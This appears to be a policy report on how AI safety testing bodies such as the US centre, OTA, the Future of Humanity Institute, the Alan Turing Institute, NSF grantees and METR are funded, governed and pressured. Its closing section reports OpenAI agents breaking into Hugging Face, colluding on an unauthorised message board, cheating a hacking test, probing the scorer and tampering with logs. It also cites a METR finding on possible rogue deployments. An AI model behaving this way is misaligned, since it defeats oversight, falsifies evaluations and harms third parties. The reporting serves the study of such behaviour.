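The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer puts the centre's funding this year at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times as much. Its figure for the centre is higher because it counts a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating government technology. Both comparisons put the British budget at a little over $80 million.

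The loan increases this year's funding by half, but it is temporary. Britain has a little more than three times as many staff as the US centre, a smaller advantage than it has in funding, and October's £120 million may widen both gaps.

Trump's officials do not seem to have used money to punish the centre in 2026. But in 2025 they gave it more work without funding it, which has a similar effect over a longer period. A small budget also makes other pressures worse. For example, an office with few staff suffers more when experienced people leave, and the Associated Press reports that the centre has had departures.

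OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give it more money and support. A company has good reason to want this, since a good government tester finds flaws before criminals do and its approval is more credible than the company's own assurance. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in Axios that because companies have an incentive to advertise their models' power, it is even more important that the government can evaluate the models itself.

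### What the centre still does, and what nobody can check

Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer over the summer that it was continuing its evaluations and research much as it had since the Biden administration. Many in Washington rate its technical staff among the best in government. Under its third name, the centre has also worked with Scale AI on the chemistry benchmark, and Scale published the results. Publishing through a company may be a way round the halt, as long as the company wants the findings released.

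Outsiders can no longer check what others say about the centre's work. After the June export ban, Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", as Mitchell reported. That may well be true, but Anthropic had the most to gain from the statement, and the centre could not publish its own account. The public also can't tell whether the centre's tests supported the ban, supported lifting it, or had no bearing on either decision.

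The new process is also hard to check from outside. The NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model depends on classified tests, and the framework for companies is unpublished. If a developer releases a powerful model, nobody outside the government and the company can find out whether the model crossed the threshold, whether the company offered the full 30 days, or whether testers objected. The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. Outsiders would struggle to see those gaps because the framework is secret.

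It has become hard to judge whether the centre is good at its job. Transformer reported that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none that the American centre found. The centre's staff found a way to hijack ChatGPT Agent in 2025, so they have the skills. In 2026 they may have lacked time or money, looked for other things, or found flaws that the government classified.

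## Whether a law would protect the US centre

No act of Congress established the US centre, so officials could rewrite its duties in 2025 and stop it publishing in 2026 without asking any legislator. Writing the centre into law, the obvious remedy, might not keep it open. In 1972 Congress passed a law creating a research office of its own, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and closed it 23 years later without repealing the law.

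### An office that still exists on paper

OTA's job was to give members of Congress unbiased information about how new technologies might affect the economy, society and people's health. President Richard Nixon signed its founding act in October 1972. The act put a board in charge of the office's policies. The leaders of the two houses chose six senators and six representatives for it, "equally divided by party", according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). The director joined them without a vote. In a summary of the act, the Congressional Research Service (1972) explained that the chair of any committee could request a study, alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board and the director could also start one. The majority party therefore could not decide alone what the office did.

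OTA produced nearly 750 assessments and shorter papers before it closed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*. In 1995 it had around 200 staff and a budget of $22 million ($37 million in 2019 prices).

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after pledging to cut the legislature's own staff, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was small enough to eliminate entirely. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a history written while the office was under threat, records the Senate Republican Policy Committee's argument that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. Opponents had raised the same objections before the office existed. In 1995 the new majority gave OTA enough money to close and then stopped funding it. Congress never repealed the 1972 act that created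 the office, so it still exists in law, without staff or money.

Congress could end OTA this way because it votes separately on authorisation and appropriation. Repealing an authorisation normally requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, but one house can sometimes defund a body by refusing the money and holding out. OTA's evenly split board could not prevent this, because the full membership of each house votes on the budget and a bare majority wins.

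In 2003 and 2004, supporters proposed restoring OTA's funding or creating a new body, but none of the proposals revived the office (Knezo, 2005, *Technology Assessment in Congress*). In 2018 Congress ordered a study of its needs for advice on science and technology, which went to the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises government. The academy recommended strengthening two existing offices and appointing a science adviser to Congress. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because Congress had been building a similar capability at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) since 2002 (Sargent, 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). The case for reviving the office was harder to make once GAO had begun to do some of OTA's work.

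### Why the Government Accountability Office lasted

GAO audits federal spending for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a 15-year term, longer than any president can stay in office, and only Congress can remove them early. Congress instructed GAO to begin technology assessments as a pilot in 2002, and GAO had produced 16 by 2019. That year it set up a science and technology office with 49 analysts and, according to Sargent, planned to expand it to 140.

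GAO's size and main job explain its survival better than its head's 15-year term does. The term protects a person from dismissal, but GAO still needs an appropriation every year, as OTA did, and Congress closed OTA by ending its funding. In 2019 GAO had 3,250 employees and $589 million, so its technology analysts were a small part of an agency that Congress used every day. A majority elected on a promise to cut spending also has a use for auditors who look for waste.

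The Encyclopedia.com article *Office of Technology Assessment* gives as another reason that OTA had presented itself as a neutral source of information and so could not show how it differed from the larger Congressional Research Service. This is only half persuasive, because GAO also depends on a reputation for neutrality. The point about duplication is stronger, because nobody could plausibly claim that another office would do GAO's audits.

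Technology assessment survived inside GAO, but Congress had no assessments of its own for about seven years and then received fewer than one a year until 2019. OTA had averaged more than 30 publications a year, though many were much shorter than a full assessment.

The US centre looks more like OTA than GAO. It is small, and since Trump's June order it has had rivals in testing models' hacking ability. An official who wanted to close it could argue, as the Republican committee did about OTA in 1995, that others can do its work.

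Unlike the centre, OTA belonged to Congress, so no president could give it orders and only Congress could close it. The centre's troubles have come almost entirely from the executive, while Congress has continued to fund it, with up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026. A law would therefore address the danger the centre has faced, but would do little to stop Congress from closing it, as it did with OTA.

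### The House bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, on 18 June 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. A week later the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0. The bill's terms are in the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version Obernolte put to the committee.

The Commerce Secretary would have 60 days to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, and three months to appoint a director. This would be the centre's fourth name, although its initials would return to CAISI. The draft's table of contents mistakenly still uses the 2025 name.

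The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, which would permit the spending but not provide the money. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" for the number of jobs the centre would have. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but, as Roll Call reported, did not want the figure to endanger the bill's progress.

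Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift a 15-person cap on technical experts the centre could hire outside normal federal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The House Science Committee's record of the meeting lists another withdrawn amendment, from the Democrat Zoe Lofgren, on appropriations and loan repayment. It probably concerned the $10 million the centre has borrowed from a federal technology fund.

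The committee did accept three changes to the centre's research duties. The centre would have to work on standards for AI agents, support research into explaining how models reach their answers, and assess trends in AI systems that do AI research by themselves. George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed the third change five months before the directors of the British institute wrote to their prime minister about the same subject.

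Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and H.R. 9363 was still not law in early December. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of H.R. 9363 will probably have to reintroduce it.

### Six means of control under the bill

The bill would close one of the six means of control for a few years, narrow two and leave three open.

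| Means of control | Under the House bill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The Secretary must have a centre inside NIST, until the law expires after five years | Closed for five years |
| Money | Congress may give up to $20 million a year, and still votes on the sum each year | Open |
| Appointments | The Secretary chooses the director, who has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal | Open |
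| Remit | The law lists the duties, and the director may add to them | Narrowed |
| Publication | The director may publish evaluations but does not have to | Narrowed |
| Access to models | Companies sign agreements if they wish | Open |

If Congress passed the bill in the first nine months of 2027, its protection for the centre's existence would expire in fiscal year 2032, under the president elected in 2028. That president could end the protection by letting the law lapse. Until then, a Secretary could comply with the law by keeping a centre of five people.

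A law would fix the centre's remit according to what its drafters think important when they write it. The list of tasks in Obernolte's bill follows much of the one Howard Lutnick gave the centre in June 2025. It leaves out Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation, and the director could exchange staff and information with similar institutes in friendly countries. But the word "safety" appears nowhere in the version Obernolte put to the committee. His bill would make part of the 2025 reorientation harder to undo, whereas a law passed in 2024 would have protected an institute whose first goal was to advance the science of AI safety.

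The White House would also keep some influence over the definition of the systems that the centre tests, because the director would have to settle it with the president's science adviser, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the cybersecurity agency. A narrow definition could shrink the research without any change to the list of duties, though the director could still choose to evaluate other relevant systems.

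The bill would do more to protect the publication of evaluations than its word "may" suggests, because the director would decide whether to release them. A White House official who wanted to keep an evaluation unpublished, as in June, would need the director's consent, but the Secretary could dismiss a director who refused. Companies would get a separate veto over the release of any information they had supplied, and might try to extend it to test results that depended on early access to a model.

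The Secretary would also have to send two congressional committees a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and staffing gaps, and on new AI capabilities that could affect national security. This would have given legislators some information during the halt to publication, though from Lutnick rather than the scientists.

Several of the bill's protections therefore depend on the director keeping the job. A fixed term with limits on dismissal is probably the most useful feature the centre could copy from GAO, although the 15-year term of GAO's head does not explain why GAO survived. The House bill would have given no extra protection to Collin Burns, who lasted less than a week as director in April.

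The bill would help with the centre's other weakness, its distance from decision-makers. The director would have a place in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convened, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The former director Chris Fall could have used both rights in June, when officials were deciding whether to pull Anthropic's models from the market. These rights would also replace the staff's informal reporting line to the White House with one that Congress could ask about.

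The bill would leave the centre's access to companies' models as it is. It would give the director no regulatory or enforcement power, and would forbid federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity using information a company had shared about it. Companies will probably show more to testers who cannot act on what they learn, but a company could still ignore a dangerous finding, as it can now.

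### Three proposals with powers

Other legislators want to give the Commerce Department a regulator. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released an early version, a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it would have moved the centre out of NIST, authorised $100 million a year for it and put it in charge of independent auditors who would check AI developers. In return, the draft would have overridden many state laws on AI. State attorneys general would have shared enforcement so that "the federal government isn't a single point of failure", according to the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office. Few American proposals have tried so openly to guard against a change of government in Washington.

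In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts the bill among three serious proposals under consideration in early December. All three would have a regulator in the Commerce Department set up tests for advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

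| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards; the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Require approval before any release of an advanced model |
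| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

Maloy is the only Republican formally behind any of the three bills, and her SAFE AI Act would change the US centre most. The centre now has to ask for access to models. Under the act, it could require companies to keep within limits on how fast their models' abilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

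Any of the three would go further than the House bill on access, because a developer could no longer decline to have its models checked. They would also give anyone who wanted to influence the result more reason to use the other means of control. Today a politician who suppresses a finding keeps it from the public. If the same department could also block releases, that politician could let a dangerous model through or keep a rival's model off the market. The June ban on Anthropic's models showed how little say the centre's scientists might have in such a decision.

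The sponsors have considered some of this. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises due process for companies and describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could still act if the Commerce Department did not. MONITOR and FRONTIER would spread testing among organisations whose staff the Secretary does not employ, but the power to decide which organisations qualify would still matter a great deal.

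Timing is the SAFE AI Act's largest weakness. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in the first half of 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028, leaving most of the work of running them to the next administration.

### A new majority in January 2027

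Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January. For the centre this is roughly the reverse of 1995. Democrats on the science committee voted unanimously for the House bill, and their amendments added to the centre's work. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, which handles NIST. She co-sponsors *S. 3952* (2026), the Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act. That bill would also write the centre into law, with a director appointed by the Secretary, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In October she published her own principles for regulating AI, which include a role for the government in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

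Trump can still veto any of these bills, and two thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. Congress has a better chance of protecting the centre through its funding than through a separate law, because the centre's few million dollars are part of a much larger spending bill that a president needs to sign. Democratic committee chairs will also be able to subpoena the evaluations that the centre has been unable to publish since June. Neither approach needs a separate law, but both would last only as long as the majority. The whole House and a third of the Senate are up for election in November 2028, and the next majority will hold its own vote on the centre's funding.

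## University centres under political and administrative pressure

Universities can offer safety researchers some protections that neither the US centre nor OTA had. They get money from several sources, no minister appoints their managers, and their professors usually hold permanent posts, so research that a future government might dislike should be safer there. Three cases test that idea, and different people held the six means of control in each.

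The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of Oxford University. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, is a charity that universities founded and the state mostly funds. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) gives grants to university research teams.

| Means of control | FHI | Alan Turing Institute | A US team with an NSF grant |
|---|---|---|---|
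| Legal basis | Oxford, which could close it | Its trustees, under charity law | The university employs the team; NSF can end the grant |
| Money | Donors gave it; the philosophy faculty could stop FHI raising more | Mostly the state | NSF, from a budget that Congress votes |
| Appointments | The faculty and the university | The trustees | The university |
| Remit | FHI's director | The trustees, within conditions on state money | Researchers propose; NSF chooses |
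| Publication | FHI's researchers | The institute | The researchers |
| Access to models | Companies | Companies | Companies |

### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Its staff studied dangers that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, more than a decade before any government had an AI safety institute. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in the early years the few staff sometimes took on less relevant projects to bring in money.

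Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* brought more money to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The foundation Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. FHI grew to about 40 staff.

In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money, and much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent. FHI had always hired on contracts of two or three years, so that it could part with people who didn't fit. The faculty could therefore shrink the institute without dismissing anyone, by letting contracts expire. By mid-2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and on 16 April 2024 the university closed the institute.

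Ordinary administration did damage too. Sandberg recalls that a small grant took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes a project to forecast COVID-19 worldwide. A donor offered to pay for it, but the university found the money too difficult to accept, partly because the researchers wanted to hire outside software engineers.

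The faculty had grounds for complaint. FHI had outgrown it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Some staff travelled without risk assessments, and the faculty once had to pay for a guest's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work at FHI, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and told Bostrom that FHI had suffered because Bostrom put his own research ahead of its relations with the university. Sandberg also admits that FHI neglected university politics. Most of the evidence comes from FHI's side, since the faculty's chair declined to comment and Oxford gave Ough only a general statement. The former staff's criticisms of their own institute are therefore the most believable part of the evidence.

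In January 2023 Bostrom published, and apologised for, a racist email he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, then cleared him that August. Ough's sources say that during the suspension the university refused to discuss FHI's future with the rest of the staff because that was a matter for the director. The freeze began more than two years before Bostrom published the email, so the email can't explain it. Bostrom says the university told him that it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage it, and that the email played no part.

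Oxford's control over hiring and fundraising was enough to end the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), even though FHI still had millions of pounds from a donor who wanted the work to continue. Nobody at Oxford is known to have told FHI to change its subject or withhold a paper.

Many FHI researchers continued their work elsewhere. Its AI governance team, the largest, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Jade Leung, now vice-chair of the UK's AI Security Institute, was an early member of that team. Jan Leike, who also spent time at FHI, later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. Toby Ord moved to another part of Oxford to work on AI governance, and Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI.

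When FHI closed in 2024, its AI safety researchers had other places to go, because companies, governments and nonprofits were all paying for research that FHI had helped to start. They would have had few if Oxford had closed it in 2012. The freeze was harder on people who had not yet established themselves, because it stopped the intake of research scholars, whom FHI had paid to spend two years finding a subject.

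### The Alan Turing Institute and the minister's letter

Five months after renaming the AI Safety Institute, Peter Kyle turned his attention to the Alan Turing Institute, which opened in 2015 as a centre for data science, took on AI in 2017 and is backed by more than a dozen universities. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) had already reported an independent review's finding that the way these backers governed the institute was holding it back. The Conservative government nevertheless gave it £100 million that year.

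The Turing is a charity whose trustees set its direction, and Kyle could not give them orders. In July 2025 he wrote to its chair, Doug Gurr, asking the institute to prioritise "defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" under leaders who reflected that focus. Holyrood's *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* quotes him acknowledging the institute's independence, then pointing to its "current reliance on public funding". Holyrood's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* reports that he also said future government money would depend on "delivery of the vision" in the letter.

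In August, staff sent a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission. The BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* reported that they had warned the institute was at risk of collapse after Kyle threatened to withdraw its funding. Gurr replied that the Turing would "step up" its defence work. By mid-September the chief executive, Jean Innes, had resigned, and Starmer had moved Kyle to another post.

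The government then relied on the institute's independence, which Kyle had just disregarded. Lord Vallance, the science minister, told Parliament that the institute was responsible for handling complaints from its own staff. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) records that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most state research money, had received an anonymous complaint and passed it to the institute to investigate.

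The institute dropped 78 projects. Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* attributes this to the letter, but a commentator in UnHerd (2025) wrote that the complaints came from staff who had lost their projects because the institute was short of money. Critics also thought the institute had achieved too little. The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, wanted it "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). The letter and the shortage of money probably both led to the cuts, since managers had to drop something and Kyle had told them what to keep.

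The old programme did not return after Kyle left. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, reports that the Charity Commission gave the trustees regulatory advice in March 2026 and that Gurr resigned on 1 April. That month the institute's funder, UKRI, published its own assessment, which judged the institute against the focus Kyle had requested. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the science but called the institute's strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". It recommended a single mission, with "national resilience, security and defence at its core", and the return of external scientific advice.

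The new chief executive, George Williamson, previously ran a government unit that builds devices for the intelligence agencies. Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*, reports that he plans to focus the institute on national resilience, from guarding critical systems to spotting disinformation from foreign states. The institute may also build small British models, so that the country has some AI it can use without anyone's permission. Four months after the American export ban on Anthropic's models, he warned that political and commercial pressures could cut off Britain's access to foreign systems.

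Williamson also said he had seen no convincing evidence for the percentages people in the AI industry quote for the chance of human extinction. Seven weeks later, the directors of the AI Security Institute warned Andy Burnham that nobody could guarantee control of much more capable systems. The two positions are compatible, but they suggest that research on loss of control is unlikely to grow at the Turing.

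The change of direction was still incomplete in October 2026, when the institute's job adverts listed the environment and sustainability as mission areas alongside defence and fundamental AI research. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that reviewers had found "positive progress". By then Kyle, Starmer and Gurr had left their posts and the department Kyle had run no longer existed, but the defence mission remained in place.

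### The National Science Foundation's cancelled grants

Researchers propose projects to the National Science Foundation (NSF), and when the agency funds one, the money goes to the university. Federal rules let NSF end grants that no longer fit its priorities, and in April 2025 it began doing so in bulk. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, congratulated the agency on cancelling 402 "wasteful" diversity grants worth $233 million, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). By 8 July NSF had ended more than 1,600 projects worth over $1 billion in total, compared with an annual budget of about $9 billion.

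The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Association of Physics Teachers v. National Science Foundation* gives the agency's stock explanation, that the projects "no longer effectuate the program goals or agency priorities". The agency did not accuse the researchers of wrongdoing.

Researchers went to court, with mixed results. In California, six brought a class action against NSF and two other agencies over grants across the University of California's ten campuses. Judge Rita Lin ruled for them on 23 June 2025 (Science, 2025). The administration then suspended grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the Los Angeles campus, UCLA, alleging antisemitism and discrimination against women athletes. Lin extended her order to these grants on 12 August, and NSF restored its share immediately.

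The American Association of Physics Teachers and other groups sued the National Science Foundation in Washington over its mass cancellations and asked Judge Jia Cobb to stop them until she had decided the case. Lakhani (2025) reported in *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn* that she refused in September 2025. In March 2026 she rejected the agency's request to dismiss the groups' main claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026). By then, a court order in favour of professors in California had been in place for nine months.

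Grant Witness, a project that tracks cancelled grants, put the total lost at $693 million in its *NSF Report for Week of Mar 23, 2026* (2026). By then NSF had almost stopped cancelling grants, but it was also making few new ones, and researchers who never receive a grant have no termination to challenge in court. Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications, counted 613 new awards partway through the 2026 fiscal year, about a fifth of the usual pace.

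### What happened to grants on AI safety

Few of the cancelled grants concerned AI safety in the sense of weapons or loss of control. In an early count of 1,043 terminations, Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* lists 85 in computer science, worth about $45 million. Education and the social sciences accounted for nearly two thirds of the total. The political objection was to work on diversity and misinformation, so the cuts fell hardest on research into AI's effects on society.

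Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost an NSF grant for teaching people to understand AI. Zimmer and Miller (2025) report that she received no official explanation and had thought it was the safest of her three NSF grants. She guessed that the agency cancelled it because its summary contained the word "misinformation". Kelley and DiMolfetta, in *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, found that the agency also cancelled projects on detecting deepfakes and protecting computer-controlled physical systems.

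NSF had a programme specifically for AI safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*. Its stated purpose was to fund research on AI systems that stay reliable in extreme events and on ways to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. NSF ran it with the foundations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, and announced awards worth $10.9 million. The programme's web page is now marked as archived, but this doesn't show a political decision, because agencies routinely archive calls for proposals once they close. It is unclear whether NSF cancelled any of the awards.

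The programme was small even if every award survived. Its total of $10.9 million is about what the US centre receives in a year, and less than half of the £27 million that the UK institute and its partners have raised for alignment research. American academics who want to work on alignment may therefore lose less from NSF's troubles than colleagues in education. They can also apply to foundations and the British fund. Researchers who study bias or misinformation have lost more and may find it harder to replace.

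### Speed, reach and permanent posts

Governments cannot give orders to professors as they can to civil servants, but they can quickly stop funding university research. NSF ended hundreds of grants within days, about as fast as White House officials silenced the US centre in 2026. Persuading an independent body to study something else takes much longer. The Turing took more than a year to turn towards defence, whereas Kyle had changed the British institute's remit in one speech.

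The "piecemeal" part is better supported. NSF's cuts spared most computing research, and Fiesler lost one grant out of three. A minister who changes a government institute's remit changes it for everyone there. But university researchers can lose money over disputes unrelated to their work. When the administration suspended UCLA's grants over alleged antisemitism, a scientist there could have lost funding without anyone in Washington objecting to the research.

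University researchers could also sue over their cancelled agreements, and in California they won. It is hard to see who could have sued over the halt to publication at the US centre, whose staff work for the government that imposed it.

Tenured professors and other established academics can lose a grant and keep writing about the same subject, but university research also depends on students, postdoctoral researchers and programmers, whose jobs often end with the grant. The American Institute of Physics reported on Tyssowski, a postdoctoral researcher whose five-year award from the National Institutes of Health was meant to lead to a faculty job. After a court ruling marked the award for reinstatement, she still had "no idea" whether she would receive the remaining four years of funding.

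Most FHI staff had no such protection, because the institute's managers preferred short contracts. At the Turing, staff whose projects had ended faced redundancy. Professors can continue working on a subject, but without junior colleagues they will get less done, and the next generation may train in something else.

Universities best protected researchers' ability to publish. FHI's staff kept publishing throughout the freeze, although from 2022 they could no longer update their website. NSF could withdraw Fiesler's funding but could not stop her from publishing what she had already found. Academics face pressure earlier, when they apply for grants. If a single word in a summary might lose them the grant, they have a reason to leave it out or choose another subject.

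### The outlook for 2027

The main problem at NSF is getting the agency to award its money, not a shortage of votes for science in Congress. The Republican Congress rejected the White House's plan to cut the agency's budget by 55%, and Granted AI puts the final sum for 2026 at $8.75 billion, only 3.4% below the 2024 level. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and they may do more for university researchers by holding hearings on the missing grants than by voting for a bigger budget.

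NSF has also found new ways to withhold money. In April 2026 it suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, claiming that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. In May, *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reported the first outright termination since 2025. Lin's injunction covers future form letters that give no specific reason for ending a grant, so suspensions or terminations based on a specific allegation against a university may be harder to overturn, even if the allegation is weak.

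In Britain, Williamson has a new mission and an encouraging review, but UKRI, the Turing's main funder, is changing too. Research Agenda's *UKRI, transformed* (2026) describes a year in which UKRI "ripped up whole budget lines" and came under a Burnham government with its own views on research. Ministers could decide that the AI Security Institute, which is now in the Cabinet Office and has far more money, should do some of the Turing's security work. The Turing's trustees could refuse to give up that work, but they would struggle to pay for it without state funding.

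## METR and the independent nonprofit as a home

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. It is not part of a university or government department and takes no money from AI companies. Its donors and the AI companies have the most outside influence over it, and the companies decide whether its staff can see anything that the public can't.

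### Origins, staff and money

According to Longterm Wiki, former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes started METR in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another Berkeley nonprofit. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, later became head of AI safety at the US centre. According to METR's *Updates*, the team became a separate nonprofit and took its present name in December 2023. It now lists more than 30 technical and operations staff.

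In 2025, METR had an operating budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million, and no single source provided half of that revenue, according to Impala's profile of the charity, *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*. In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million, as much as the US centre would receive in seven years at its present allocation.

METR's listed donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's AI law. METR refuses donations from the leading AI companies and their employees, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies, which any of them could stop providing.

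Not every evaluator agrees with this policy. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from Apollo Research, which also tests models, argues that evaluators should be paid fairly for their work, as they are in older industries. Payment would let the field grow beyond what donors will fund, and the people who profit from AI would pay to have it checked. But a company that pays an evaluator can also replace it with a more lenient one. METR's policy has a drawback too. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explained that METR must compete with AI companies to hire the people it needs.

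| Means of control | Who holds it at METR |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | METR's board; the tax authority can withdraw its tax exemption |
| Money | Donors |
| Appointments | METR's board and managers |
| Remit | METR |
| Publication | METR, except that companies can remove their confidential information |
| Access to models | Companies |

### Access to unreleased models

METR's access to companies' models began informally. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR as saying that it had tried out some test procedures with Anthropic and OpenAI but had no formal arrangements or commitments on access.

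By early 2026, METR had much more access to AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR staff used the companies' most capable internal models and learned how the companies were using them. METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge.

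On 15 October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, desks, and nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

METR's nationality may have helped it get access to models. In September it published a summary of its pre-deployment tests of Claude Opus 5.5, and that same month Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute.

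### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR argued that independent researchers should investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Within a month METR had done such an investigation, for which two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a repost of their findings.

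OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the investigators found that about 1,200 of them had been communicating on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on every task in their hacking test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

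OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the test's answers, but the investigators thought the main motive was to learn how the scoring worked. Hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are studying the scorer.

Six days is a short time, and OpenAI defined the incident as the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI says that on 19 July, after that period, five agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes.

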